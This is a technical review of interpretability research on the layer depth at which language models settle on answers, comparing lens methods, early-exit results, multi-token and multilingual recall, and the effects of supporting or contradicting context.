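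They propose that the model works through a series of tasks, determining the top token first, then the second, and so on. To support this, they trained a simple classifier to identify from a layer's state which token the model was determining. The classifier was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They balanced the training data so that it could not identify the token from the layer's depth alone.

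But the classifier reached 86.1% accuracy in the GPT2-XL with random weights, which showed the same order, compared with 33.3% for guessing. An untrained model hasn't learned to determine one token before another, so part of the effect probably comes from how rankings behave. A token in second place can lose its position by moving up or down, while a token in first place can only move down.

The gaps between scores also tend to shrink further down the ranking. For example, if the highest scores follow an exponential distribution, the average gap between first and second place is twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. If later layers changed all the scores by random amounts of similar size, the lower ranks would then change more often and take more layers to settle. This would be enough to make "Berlin" settle before "located" and "home" for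 the prompt "The capital of Germany is", even if the model did not switch from one task to the next.

### Stopping early

If the last layers only rearrange the alternatives, a model could skip them and give the same answer. Engineers call this early exit and use it to save computation. It also tests whether the remaining layers affect the answer.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that the layers after the Hard Decision Layer can be removed without hurting performance on multiple-choice questions. Their results support this for Qwen3-4B with lettered options, where the last 11 layers changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, but not for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy still rose after layer 18, from 0.59 to 0.74 on QASC and from 0.63 to 0.80 on CommonsenseQA, so removing its last 14 layers would hurt performance.

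Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tried a stopping rule that no real system could use. At each layer, it compares the scores for the whole vocabulary with the final scores, which it knows in advance, and stops once the cosine similarity passes a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while accuracy fell by no more than about 5 percentage points. On 100 MMLU questions, the savings were tiny:

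| Model | Accuracy with all layers | Accuracy with early exit | Share of layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% |

In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, that is an average of 1.5 layers per token and about one layer for every 17 tokens, respectively.

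This seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3-4B, where the choice was almost always fixed with 11 layers to go. However, the two experiments used different models and different criteria. The Qwen3-4B experiment measured only whether one of four letters stayed ahead of the other three. The stopping rule requires tens of thousands of scores to resemble their final values, and most of those scores have no bearing on the next token. The models tested with the stopping rule could also generate up to 1,024 tokens, so one token changed by an early exit could alter everything after it.

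Wei and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what early exit can save, but the limit applies only to this kind of stopping rule. A rule given the final top token in advance could stop at the commitment layer and output the same token. It would still need some way to supply the states from the skipped layers, because later tokens attend to them. Lioubashevski and colleagues tried a more practical version in GPT2-XL, stopping when their classifier indicated that the model had moved on to the second-ranked token. This rule balanced accuracy and computation better than stopping when the top probability was high or when the state had stopped changing.

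The remaining layers can change the full distribution substantially even when they no longer change the top token. A model can often skip some of them for a one-word answer such as "Berlin", but Llama's gains on multiple-choice questions show that it isn't safe to stop at the layer with the largest jump.

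## How the depth varies with the model, the fact and the wording of the answer

The number of layers a model could skip depends partly on the word it is about to produce. Gupta and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens in GPT2-XL (48 layers) and in Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B (32 layers each). At layer 10, the top-ranked token matched the model's final choice almost twice as often when that choice was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective.

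Function words tend to appear early because frequent tokens rank first in most of the early readouts, although in Pythia-6.9B the ten most frequent make up only about a third of the final predictions. The tuned lens could have caused this early lead, since frequent tokens count for more in its training. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained a lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight, and it was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers. This is good evidence that the lens's training doesn't explain the early lead of "the", though they didn't repeat the test with other tokens. With the plain logit lens, rare tokens lead in the early layers instead, probably because it can't decode those states.

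When a prompt limits the possible answers, the models first rank the valid options highly and then choose among them. Gupta and colleagues gave them four solved examples followed by an MMLU question, and the letters A to D usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers. After that, the top-ranked letter kept changing. To confirm the two stages in Pythia-6.9B, they took a state from a sentiment prompt, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and patched it into an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.

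### The first token of a name takes the most layers

For facts, the same team used MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts, with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". They grouped the answers by length, from one to three tokens, and recorded the first layer at which each token ranked first under the tuned lens. They included only answers the model got right.

One-token answers first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B. The first token of a longer answer did so only at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

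The later tokens are easy to explain because once the text ends in "New York", a model can produce "City" from those two words without retrieving the statue's location.

The gap between one-token answers and the first token of longer ones is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of a longer answer before it can start. But vocabularies tend to give single tokens to frequent words, so the one-token answers are probably also more familiar names, and familiarity alone could lead the model to settle on them in earlier layers. The results for wrong answers also suggest that anticipation isn't the whole explanation. When the models recalled a false fact, longer answers took no more layers on average than one-token answers, although a wrong two-token name needs as much anticipation as a right one.

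The averages for different token positions also cover different facts. For two-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first-token average comes from 353 prompts and the second-token average from 2,085. Presumably the model often got the second token right only after being given the correct first one. If so, the first-token average mostly covers facts the model could recall unaided. Those facts should be easier, so the real gap may be larger than the reported one.

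*On the Tip of the Tongue* supports the idea that the first token is the hard part, though it measures outputs, not layers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, entropy was highest at the answer's first token and dropped sharply afterwards. The team then gave 16 models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on multi-token answers, while a random first token lowered accuracy.

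Part of that gain comes from the information in the cue, since a few letters can rule out most names. The cue worked best when the model had already ranked the correct token high. It fixed about two thirds of the errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

### The claim that facts appear only at the last layer

Gupta and colleagues report layers between 47% and 84% of the model's depth for one-token answers and first tokens. In *MechLens*, Gao concludes that facts appear later than that, and abruptly. Gao defines the emergence layer as the first layer at which the correct answer's first token enters the top ten under the logit lens, or the last layer if the token never enters the top ten at an intermediate layer. Gao measured this layer on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people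 often answer with a popular falsehood.

| Model | Total layers | Mean emergence layer | Answers assigned to the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 26.3 | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 29.4 | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46.0 | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 27.3 | 85.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 27.4 | 89.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 30.8 | 93.4% |

These figures depend largely on the rule for missing answers. If Qwen2.5-7B ranked the true answer 500th after every layer, the rule would still record it as emerging at layer 28, the last layer. *Darkness Visible* counts such cases separately. It found that 53% of tokens never ranked first and only 3% first did so at the last layer. A rule like Gao's would have assigned all 56% to the last layer.

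Many of the TruthfulQA answers are probably missing in the same way. In one version of the test, the model has to give the single true option a higher probability than any false one. The three models Gao scored got 19% to 22% right, about the same as guessing among four or five options.

A model can also encode a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates such facts from those the model has not encoded. In 10 of the 13 models it covers, the difference between popular and rare facts was larger in recall than in encoding. Gao's rule assigns both kinds of failure to the last layer, along with any facts that actually emerge there.

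TruthfulQA answers are also whole sentences, which Gao scores by their first token. If the true answer is "The seeds pass through your digestive system", the measured depth depends on "The", which could also begin a false answer. Even for short concepts, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) treats a readable first token as only a clue to the rest of the concept.

The results for other cut-offs raise the same doubt. When Gao required first place instead of the top ten, all 817 answers in Qwen2.5-7B counted as late. Either every true answer the model gives reaches first place only at the last layer, or the expected token hardly ever ranks first at any layer. The second explanation is more likely, because the related Qwen3-4B almost always fixed its choice of letter 11 layers before the end.

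Gao's control task gives the clearest evidence of the problem. On sentiment classification, only 0.5% of answers were late in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% in Mistral-7B, which Gao takes as a sign that late emergence is specific to facts. But in Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B, 100% were late. Gao reasonably leaves these two models out of the comparison because they can't do the task without examples. Their results still show that the measure can class an answer as late simply because the model can't do the task, and Gao did not filter the factual questions in the same way.

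### Why a second lens doesn't settle it

Gao defends the result by noting that a tuned lens gives nearly the same rate for Qwen2.5-7B as the logit lens, 85.7% compared with 85.9%. This addresses the concern that the logit lens might have missed answers it couldn't decode, but not the problem of answers that the model never gives. A tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final distribution. If the true answer is outside the top ten there, a well-trained lens should usually leave it outside at earlier layers too, and both lenses then count it as late.

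The lenses also agree less than the two percentages suggest. They gave the same layer for 74.9% of the questions. Even if that was always the last layer, at least 11% of the questions had the last layer under the logit lens but an earlier one under the tuned lens, and about as many had the reverse. Each lens found an earlier layer for only about 14% of the questions, and these were mostly different questions for the two lenses.

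The two lenses differ even more on the layer where answers emerge. The mean emergence layer was 27.3 under the logit lens and 25.1 under the tuned lens. Without the answers assigned to layer 28, the mean is about layer 23 for the logit lens and about layer 8 for the tuned lens. One likely reason is that some answers begin with common words such as "The", which a tuned lens ranks highly in the early layers whatever the question.

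Gao also reports that removing the final normalisation left the emergence layers unchanged, and concludes that late emergence is a property of the residual stream. But the normalisation mainly rescales the whole vector, which can't change the ranking of the tokens, so this result is unsurprising.

Some of the finer patterns have the same weakness. Gao contrasts memorised facts with those a model can work out. In Qwen2.5-7B, questions about logical falsehoods had a mean emergence layer of 22.1, whereas history questions had a mean of 28.0 with no variation. The rule would also give 28.0 with no variation if every history answer were missing.

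The differences between models are hard to interpret too. Gao links Mistral-7B's low rate to its sliding-window attention, which limits each position to the most recent few thousand tokens, but acknowledges that no experiment isolates this cause. Such a window excludes nothing from a question of a few dozen tokens, so it could affect the rate only through its effect on training. The rate was 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B but 37.3% for a version trained to follow instructions. Facts may emerge earlier in that version, or it may be more likely to begin its answer with the expected word.

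The results offer some evidence that facts become readable late, if not at the last layer. For the 115 questions where the answer became readable in Qwen2.5-7B before the last layer, the most common layers were 23, 21 and 25 out of 28. These layers were identified with the logit lens, though, and Lombardo and colleagues found that this lens puts the leading token much later in Qwen2.5 models than a tuned lens does.

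### Right answers lost between languages

One way to avoid counting facts a model doesn't know is to study questions it answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 10,000 country-related facts in 13 languages and found that they often failed to recall in one language facts they recalled in another.

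Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, looked for the layers where this goes wrong. When they asked Llama-2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it answered "Toronto", although "Ottawa" could be read in English from its intermediate layers. They then compared right and wrong answers on 2,619 facts, using 12 languages for Llama-2-7B and seven for BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model with 24 layers.

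Under the logit lens, the correct answer began to rise at about layer 12 in Llama-2-7B and layer 15 in BLOOM, both in English and in the language of the question. From layer 28 in Llama-2-7B and layer 19 in BLOOM, the English form fell while the form in the question's language kept rising. When the model's final answer was wrong, the correct one still rose in the middle layers, but the wrong one overtook it during this shift from English to the question's language.

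Wang and colleagues also compared the final position's states for the same questions in different languages. Up to about layer 9, the states were about equally similar whether or not the two questions were about the same thing. After that, the states for questions about different relations, such as a capital and an official language, began to diverge. The states for questions with the same relation but different answers diverged only from layer 12 in Llama-2-7B and layer 15 in BLOOM. In Agarwal's swaps, the relation also took effect before the answer, so two quite different methods give the same order.

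It is less certain that the change of language causes the errors. In another example, Llama-2-7B answered a Spanish question about the capital of the Netherlands with "The Hague", although "Amsterdam" had been readable in English. "The Hague" and "Toronto" are plausible wrong answers in any language. Wang and colleagues tracked the wrong answer only in the language of the question, so we don't know how "Toronto" ranked in English while "Ottawa" was rising. If it was a close second, the model's recall of the fact may have been weak before it switched to Chinese.

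They also replaced the last layers with a linear map, trained for each language on questions that the model had answered correctly. The map approximated the final state from the state at layer 30 of Llama-2-7B or layer 21 of BLOOM. Average accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% in Llama-2-7B and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM. This is direct evidence that the last layers contribute to the errors, but the map eliminated a net of only about one error in six or seven. In Llama-2-7B, the map starts two layers after the change of language begins, so it can't undo what those two layers have done.

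Tokenisation makes it harder to find the layer where a model settles on an answer in some languages. Asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica". The Chinese names of the two continents share their first token, so a lens that tracked only this token couldn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Wang and colleagues therefore judged correctness by the full answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* found that first tokens in non-Latin scripts are usually single characters. In Russian, the first token is often one Cyrillic letter, and giving the model that letter corrected relatively few errors. The layer at which such a token settles is therefore weaker evidence about the whole answer than it would be in English.

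### Whether harder problems use more layers

Answering "Ottawa" or "Amsterdam" requires one fact, but a model might need more layers for a problem that takes several steps. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested this with short family stories. In a two-step story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The longest stories in the main experiments had ten steps. Every answer was a single token, so the model did the whole computation in one run.

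Curth and colleagues first tested pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Under the logit lens, family words such as "daughter" and "uncle" became highly probable from about two thirds of the way through every model. The depth was similar within each family but differed between families, with Phi-4 earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest. They suspect that training rather than architecture determines how early the states become readable with the output matrix.

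In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. In Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for easier stories. This suggests that larger models need more depth for longer chains, but longer chains also make the prompt longer, and accuracy on the hard stories was lower overall, which makes the start of a rise harder to see.

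A model could also lose a correct answer in its later layers without any change of language. On ten-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank made of underscores. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because the model was later trained on a different prompt format.

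They then used activation patching to see when information moves between positions. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and put back the original state at one position and layer. If $d$ is the score of the original answer minus that of the new one, the recovery is

$$R=\max\left(0,\ \frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}}-d_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

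A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the preference for the original answer. In longer stories, the relation word's position generally lost its influence at an earlier layer, so its information had moved to other positions sooner. On average, the final position also gained influence earlier, which would leave more layers for working out the answer. In stories with more varied relations, the relation word's position also lost influence earlier, but the final position did not gain influence earlier.

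Fine-tuning on the task gave clearer results. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. One changed all the weights. The other used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, and applied it only to the attention parts.

After full fine-tuning, accuracy under the logit lens rose at later layers for harder stories, especially in larger models. After LoRA, it rose at about the same depth regardless of difficulty. In patching experiments, however, both kinds of model used more layers to combine information when the stories were longer. With the lens alone, the LoRA models would have seemed not to adapt their depth.

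The fully fine-tuned models lost their general ability to produce text and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, while the LoRA models handled these longer stories without losing accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses its full depth on ten steps has no layers left for more steps.

An earlier paper, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), compared models on sentence completion, school arithmetic and competition maths, and found no systematic link between difficulty and relative depth. Curth and colleagues argue that its measures were too coarse, because they averaged changes in the residual stream over every token of long answers. Most of those tokens may be easy once the first few are in place, as Gupta and colleagues found for names. Still, family stories require the model to combine relations given in the prompt, so they are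 only indirect evidence about harder questions that it must answer from memory.

### Depths that measure different things

Dividing by the number of layers makes it possible to compare a 28-layer model with a 48-layer one, but it doesn't make different measurements equivalent. Several studies have used Llama-3-8B or the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, both with 32 layers, and their figures run from 14% to 92% of the depth:

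| What the figure dates | Source | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject position needs no further processing | Hochman and colleagues | 4.6 | 14% |
| The chosen option letter improves most in rank | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | 18 | 56% |
| A swap at the final position carries over the entity | Agarwal | 20 | 63% |
| A correct one-token answer first ranks first, tuned lens | Gupta and colleagues | about 20 | 63% |
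| The first token of a longer correct answer first ranks first, tuned lens | Gupta and colleagues | about 25 | 78% |
| The first token of the true answer enters the top ten, or never does, logit lens | Gao | 29.4 | 92% |

These figures mostly don't conflict, because a model can finish processing the subject long before it chooses an answer. Their average, 61%, doesn't correspond to the depth of any event in the model. The swaps and the one-token answers both give layer 20, which is encouraging, but Agarwal's figure also covers past tenses, plurals and other tasks, so the match may be a coincidence.

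Other measures would widen the range of depths. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly. Classifiers using the model's own states became reliably better than those using other models' states starting at about layers 10 to 15, or 25% to 40% of the way from the first layer tested to the last. Signs that the answer will be correct can appear in a state before the answer itself is readable.

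In Pythia-6.9B, the layer at which an answer appears can vary widely with the choice of facts and lens. Gupta and colleagues found that correct one-token answers ranked first at about layer 15, while Gao found that answers entered the top ten at layer 30.8 on average. Ranking first is the stricter test but gives the earlier layer, so the two figures can't describe the same thing.

Comparisons are more reliable when the lens, the definition and the dataset stay the same. The best evidence here that models differ under those conditions is that one-token answers became the top-ranked prediction about five layers later in Llama-3-8B than in Pythia-6.9B. But the two models were not tested on identical sets of facts, because Gupta and colleagues used only the prompts that each model answered correctly, 1,868 for Llama-3-8B and 1,397 for Pythia-6.9B. If the additional facts that Llama recalled were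 harder, they may account for part of the difference.

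## Examples and passages that support the right answer

Text placed before "The capital of Germany is" can change which answer the model ranks first, how much probability that answer gets, and the layer at which it settles. These effects can occur separately. For example, if the added text lowers the probability of "located" and "home" only in the last few layers, the final probability of "Berlin" might rise from 40% to 90% even though "Berlin" becomes the top prediction at the same layer as before.

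To measure the effect on depth, let $c_i$ be the commitment layer for fact $i$ without the added text and $c_i^{+}$ the commitment layer with it. The commitment shift is

$$\Delta_i=c_i^{+}-c_i$$

A shift of −2 means the answer settled two layers earlier. The measure only makes sense for facts where the model gives the same answer with and without a passage. If the model outputs "Sydney" without a passage and "Canberra" with one, the two commitment layers belong to different cities, so subtracting them doesn't show how far either answer moved.

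A negative shift doesn't necessarily mean that the model identified the capital at an earlier layer. Suppose "Berlin" outranks every other city from layer 18 on, but "located" outranks "Berlin" through layer 21. Examples that rule out "located" would move the commitment layer from 22 to 18, even though "Berlin" still overtakes the other cities at layer 18. Ranking "Berlin" only against other cities would give a shift of zero.

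### Three kinds of supporting text

Solved examples, such as "The capital of France is Paris", show the format without giving the answer. If the question is then about the capital of Germany, the final position can attend to "Paris" and get the information that a city name should come next, but the model still has to move information about "Germany" to that position and find the country's capital.

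A passage that states the answer, such as "Berlin is the largest city in Germany and its capital", gives the model a shorter route to that answer. Attention can carry "Berlin" from the passage to the final position, so the model only has to pick out the right word and doesn't need to have learned the fact.

Related text that doesn't contain the answer, such as a paragraph about Germany's rivers, narrows the topic and lets attention collect information about Germany from more positions. But the model still has to recall the capital, and the text may make a wrong city such as "Cologne" more likely.

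In *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025), models did poorly with no documents or with only distractors, which are related texts that don't state the answer. They did almost perfectly once they had a document with the answer, whatever its length. A passage can also help when the model has already seen it in training. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models with public training data, and found that accuracy rose sharply when the prompt included an answer passage from that data. On SQuAD, whose questions were written about particular passages, those passages helped more than the ones from the training data.

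Accuracy doesn't show how a model reached its answer. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that a right answer given alongside a passage may come from the passage, the model's memory, or a guess that needed no evidence. Most models would answer "Berlin" with or without the passage. The paper proposes testing the same questions under four conditions: without evidence, with the full context, with retrieved passages, and with only the relevant evidence. This method compares outputs, but a comparison of layers also needs the same questions in each condition.

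### One layer earlier in GPT-2 small

Lv and colleagues put one or two solved examples before their capital-city prompts for the 12-layer GPT-2 small. The country and its capital became visible under the logit lens at layer 8 with the examples, compared with layer 9 without them.

Lv and colleagues attribute this to two heads in layer 8 whose influence on the answer grew with the number of examples. Head 11 carries the country's name to the final position, which other heads do in layers 9 and 10 when there are no examples. Head 6 attends from the final position to the capitals in the examples. They think head 6 helps the model identify that the answer should be the name of a capital, but they do not explain how the examples activate head 11.

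A one-layer shift is the smallest that a layer count can show, and it is about 8% of this model's depth. It is a change in when the words become visible, not in when the answer settles. Without examples, the capital overtakes the country at layer 10, and Lv and colleagues don't claim that this happens sooner with examples. The result also doesn't show how large the shift would be in a larger model. In a 48-layer model, it would be one layer if the shift is a fixed number of layers, or four if it is a fixed share of the depth.

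Examples have a clearer effect on probability. Without them, GPT-2 small tended to predict "located" after "France's capital is", and the country was far less probable at layer 9 than with the original wording, "the capital of France is". Adding examples removed the difference between the two wordings. This suggests that examples mainly indicate what kind of word should come next, and that a clearer prompt can partly do the same.

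Examples can also bias a model towards particular words. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal cite a 2021 finding that models doing classification favour the labels that occur most often or come last in the examples. In the capitals task, this bias would raise the probability of the cities in the examples, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". That would work against the right answer, "Berlin", so the bias can't explain why "Berlin" became more probable.

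### Reciting, copying and recalling

One might expect an answer copied from a passage to settle earlier than a recalled one, because the model can skip the step from country to capital. Causal traces of GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, offer some indirect support. For about 40 prompts, the traces add noise to one token and then restore single states, as in the Space Needle experiment. At some depth, restoring the state at the noised token stops helping and restoring the state at the final position starts to help. This depth varied with the type of prompt:

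| Type of prompt | Example | Layers where the change occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised string | ".co." followed by "uk" | about 7 to 13 |
| Stock phrase in English | "From Wikipedia, the free" followed by "encyclopedia" | about 15 to 22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" followed by "Cardiff" | about 25 to 35 |

In the traces, the information needed to complete a memorised string reaches the final position much earlier than the information needed to recall a fact. But these strings come from the model's training data, and copying from a passage in the prompt is a different process from both reciting and recalling. Like reciting, copying requires no knowledge about the subject, but the model also has to find the right place in the passage.

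The comparison has other weaknesses. The strings and phrases were easier for GPT2-XL than the facts, so the difference may partly reflect the model's confidence. The fact prompts also had more words between the noised token and the end, though this distance seemed to matter little in the few prompts that tested it.

Copied words can also become readable only in late layers, as "plasma" did in nostalgebraist's GPT-2 example. A passage that states the answer could therefore reduce the computation the model needs without making the answer readable at an earlier layer.

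### Where the answer stands in a long context

A passage is harder for a model to use when it is one of many. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and 30 relevant documents, only one of which contained the answer. They put that document in 11 different places and trained a linear probe for each layer to predict its place from the state at the final token. The main models were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers.

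When the answer document was in the middle, the probes needed more layers to reach their best accuracy. The same was true in a simpler task, looking up one of 100 random codes, where the probes reached perfect accuracy by layer 13. In both tasks, the best probe located the answer more often than the model gave it, so the final position can encode where the answer is even when the model fails to output it.

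Lu and colleagues also found that the model was less accurate for document positions that the probes identified in later layers. They conclude that locating the document in earlier layers makes a correct answer more likely. That may be true, but the result is a correlation across positions. A document in the middle of the context could be both harder to locate and harder to use, without one causing the other.

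They then followed the first token of the correct answer through the layers on 1,000 prompts. Its score rose slightly and almost identically for every position of the answer document until layer 20, where it jumped if that document came last. The score peaked at layer 31 for all positions, and the peak was higher the later the document appeared. But at the last layer, the score fell most when the document came last, and ended up lower than for any other position.

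As described, the readout leaves out the final normalisation, so part of the rise could come from the state vectors getting longer. The experiment shows that the position of a passage affects how the answer develops. It has no condition without documents, so it can't show whether having the passage makes the answer settle earlier.

Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, measured something closer to commitment in the same kind of task. Let $f$ be the first layer at which the correct token ranks first under the logit lens, and $c$ the layer at which it becomes final. The gap between them is

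$$g=c-f$$

On average, the correct token first took the lead at a similar depth wherever the relevant document was placed, but it took many more layers to become final when the document was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end. Kongmanee illustrates the logit lens with GPT-2 on a single sentence about Geoffrey Hinton, but doesn't name the model used for the multi-document questions. GPT-2's context window is only 1,024 tokens, which is too short for a long set of documents.

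The gap measures how much the model revises its answer, not how early it commits to one. An answer that first leads at layer 10 and settles at layer 14 has the same gap as one that first leads at layer 24 and settles at layer 28. The averages also cover different questions for each document position, because the gap exists only for answers that end up correct, and the model answered fewer questions correctly when the document was in the middle. The questions it still got right were probably the easier ones, so the true effect of the middle position could be larger than reported.

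### The words just before the answer

A prompt can also fail because of how it ends. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, the capitals of invented countries, so they knew which wordings the model had seen. One version of the model learned every fact as a statement, such as "The capital of X is Y". It produced the right capital for 99.5% of the tested facts after "The capital of X is", but for only 2.4% after "The capital of X:".

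The model had clearly learned the facts. A second version first saw other countries and capitals in five wordings, including questions and lines such as "Capital of A: B". It then learned the same new facts from the same statements as the first version, and it completed "Capital of A:" correctly for 99.3% of them. The earlier training worked almost as well when it covered currencies instead of capitals, and it still helped a good deal when its capitals were wrong.

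Jang and colleagues also found that putting an unrelated 30-token passage before each request didn't change which wordings worked. Success depended on how closely the end of the request matched the end of the training sentence. Across 16 wordings, the success rate was 2% when only the last word before the answer matched, 42% when the last two matched, 59% when the last three matched, and 97% when the last four matched.

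To find out why, they swapped states at the final position, much as Agarwal did. After the request "- Capital of X:", the first version of the model never produced the capital. When they replaced its state at layer 4 with the state from "The capital of X is", it produced the capital for 96.3% of facts. A state from a prompt about a different country worked for 95.1%, and one from a prompt about a currency for 94.6%. Since those last two states can't have supplied the right capital, they must have supplied something more general that let the model retrieve the answer for the country in the request.

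At layer 4, most of this effect comes from the word "is" itself, since a state from a prompt that named no country worked for 73.4% of facts. By layer 6, such a state worked for only 2%, while states from prompts that named a country still worked for 70% to 78%. So the useful part of the state had come to depend on the prompt naming a country, but not on which one.

These results come from a small model that learned each new fact in a single wording. Real models learn about Berlin from many wordings, so a colon should do much less harm. The effect varies even among small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained in the same way, produced the capital after "- Capital of X:" for 60.3% of facts without any intervention.

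A measurement of the effect of context should compare prompts that end in the same words. If one prompt ends in "is" and the other adds a passage and ends in "Answer:", any change in the commitment layer could come from the ending rather than the passage. A third prompt with an unrelated passage of the same length is also useful, because it shows how much of the change comes from making the prompt longer.

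### When every fact settles earlier but the average rises

Supporting text usually makes more answers correct, and this can distort the average commitment layer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without a passage, and that all 60 answers settle at layer 20. With a passage, those 60 settle at layer 19, and the model answers another 30 correctly, which settle at layer 24. The average over correct answers is now

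$$\frac{60\times19+30\times24}{90}\approx20.7$$

With the passage, the right answer settles one layer earlier (a commitment shift of −1) for every fact that has a shift, even though the average settling layer rises by 0.7. The other 30 facts have no shift because their right answer never settled without the passage.

The average can also exaggerate how much earlier answers settle. If the 30 new answers settled at layer 12, perhaps because the model copied them, the average would fall to 16.7. Answers would then appear to settle 3.3 layers earlier, although no individual answer settled more than one layer earlier.

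The solution is to report the shift only for facts that the model answers correctly both with and without the passage, and to give the layers for newly correct answers separately. Answers that the passage turns from right to wrong also need their own count, since this comparison excludes them too. The individual shifts are also worth reporting, because an average of zero could mean that nothing moved or that half the answers settled three layers earlier and half three layers later.

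### Measurements in newer models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a paired measurement for facts in a newer model, though one may exist. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used a similar method, but they didn't compare prompts with and without examples or passages.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) compares the effects of normally labeled and misleadingly labeled examples on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Under the logit lens, accuracy reached about 100% at layers 9 to 11 in both conditions, although the misleading labels made the model lose the right answer in later layers. The labels therefore made little difference to how well the model could find the right answer by the middle layers. But the task is classification, not factual recall, and because both conditions include examples, the result doesn't show the effect of adding them.

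*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares the same target words with and without added text in a 28-layer model. The added text is an instruction not to use the word, so it opposes the answer instead of supporting it. Under the logit lens, the word's probability was close to zero in both conditions through layer 21, and the two probabilities visibly diverged only in layers 22 to 27. This suggests that an instruction can act mainly on the last quarter of the model. However, probabilities near zero can hide large differences in rank, so the word could have become the top-ranked token at quite different layers in the two conditions without a visible difference in probability.

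## Statements and examples that contradict the right answer

The prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" gives a model that learned the fact in training two candidate answers, the memorised "Warsaw" and the in-context "London". If the false sentence changes the output to "London", there is no commitment shift to calculate.

In such cases, the model may first settle on "Warsaw" before its later layers replace it with "London." A lens would then show "Warsaw" ranked first at some middle layer and "London" ranked first later. But "London" could also lead from the start, or the two could rise together until "London" pulls ahead. The output would be the same in all three scenarios, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the model.

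### Famous countries resist false capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts like the one above. They gave these to the GPT-2 models and to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, let each model write a full sentence, and checked whether the sentence contained the country's real capital or the city given in the prompt.

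Pythia's training data is public, so researchers could count how often each name occurs in its 210 million documents. The more often a country's name occurred, the more often the models kept to the memorised capital. They were also less likely to adopt a false capital with a common name, such as "Beijing", than one with a rare name, such as "Palikir", the capital of Micronesia. Perhaps the models associate Beijing so strongly with China that they are less likely to name it as another country's capital, but the experiment doesn't test this.

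Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. The increase appeared first for the countries mentioned most often and spread to rarer ones as the models grew. This trend doesn't hold reliably across model families. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used nearly the same prompts and kept only capitals that each model knew. GPT-2 XL gave the memorised answer 59% of the time, while GPT-J, with about four times as many parameters, gave it 38% of the time.

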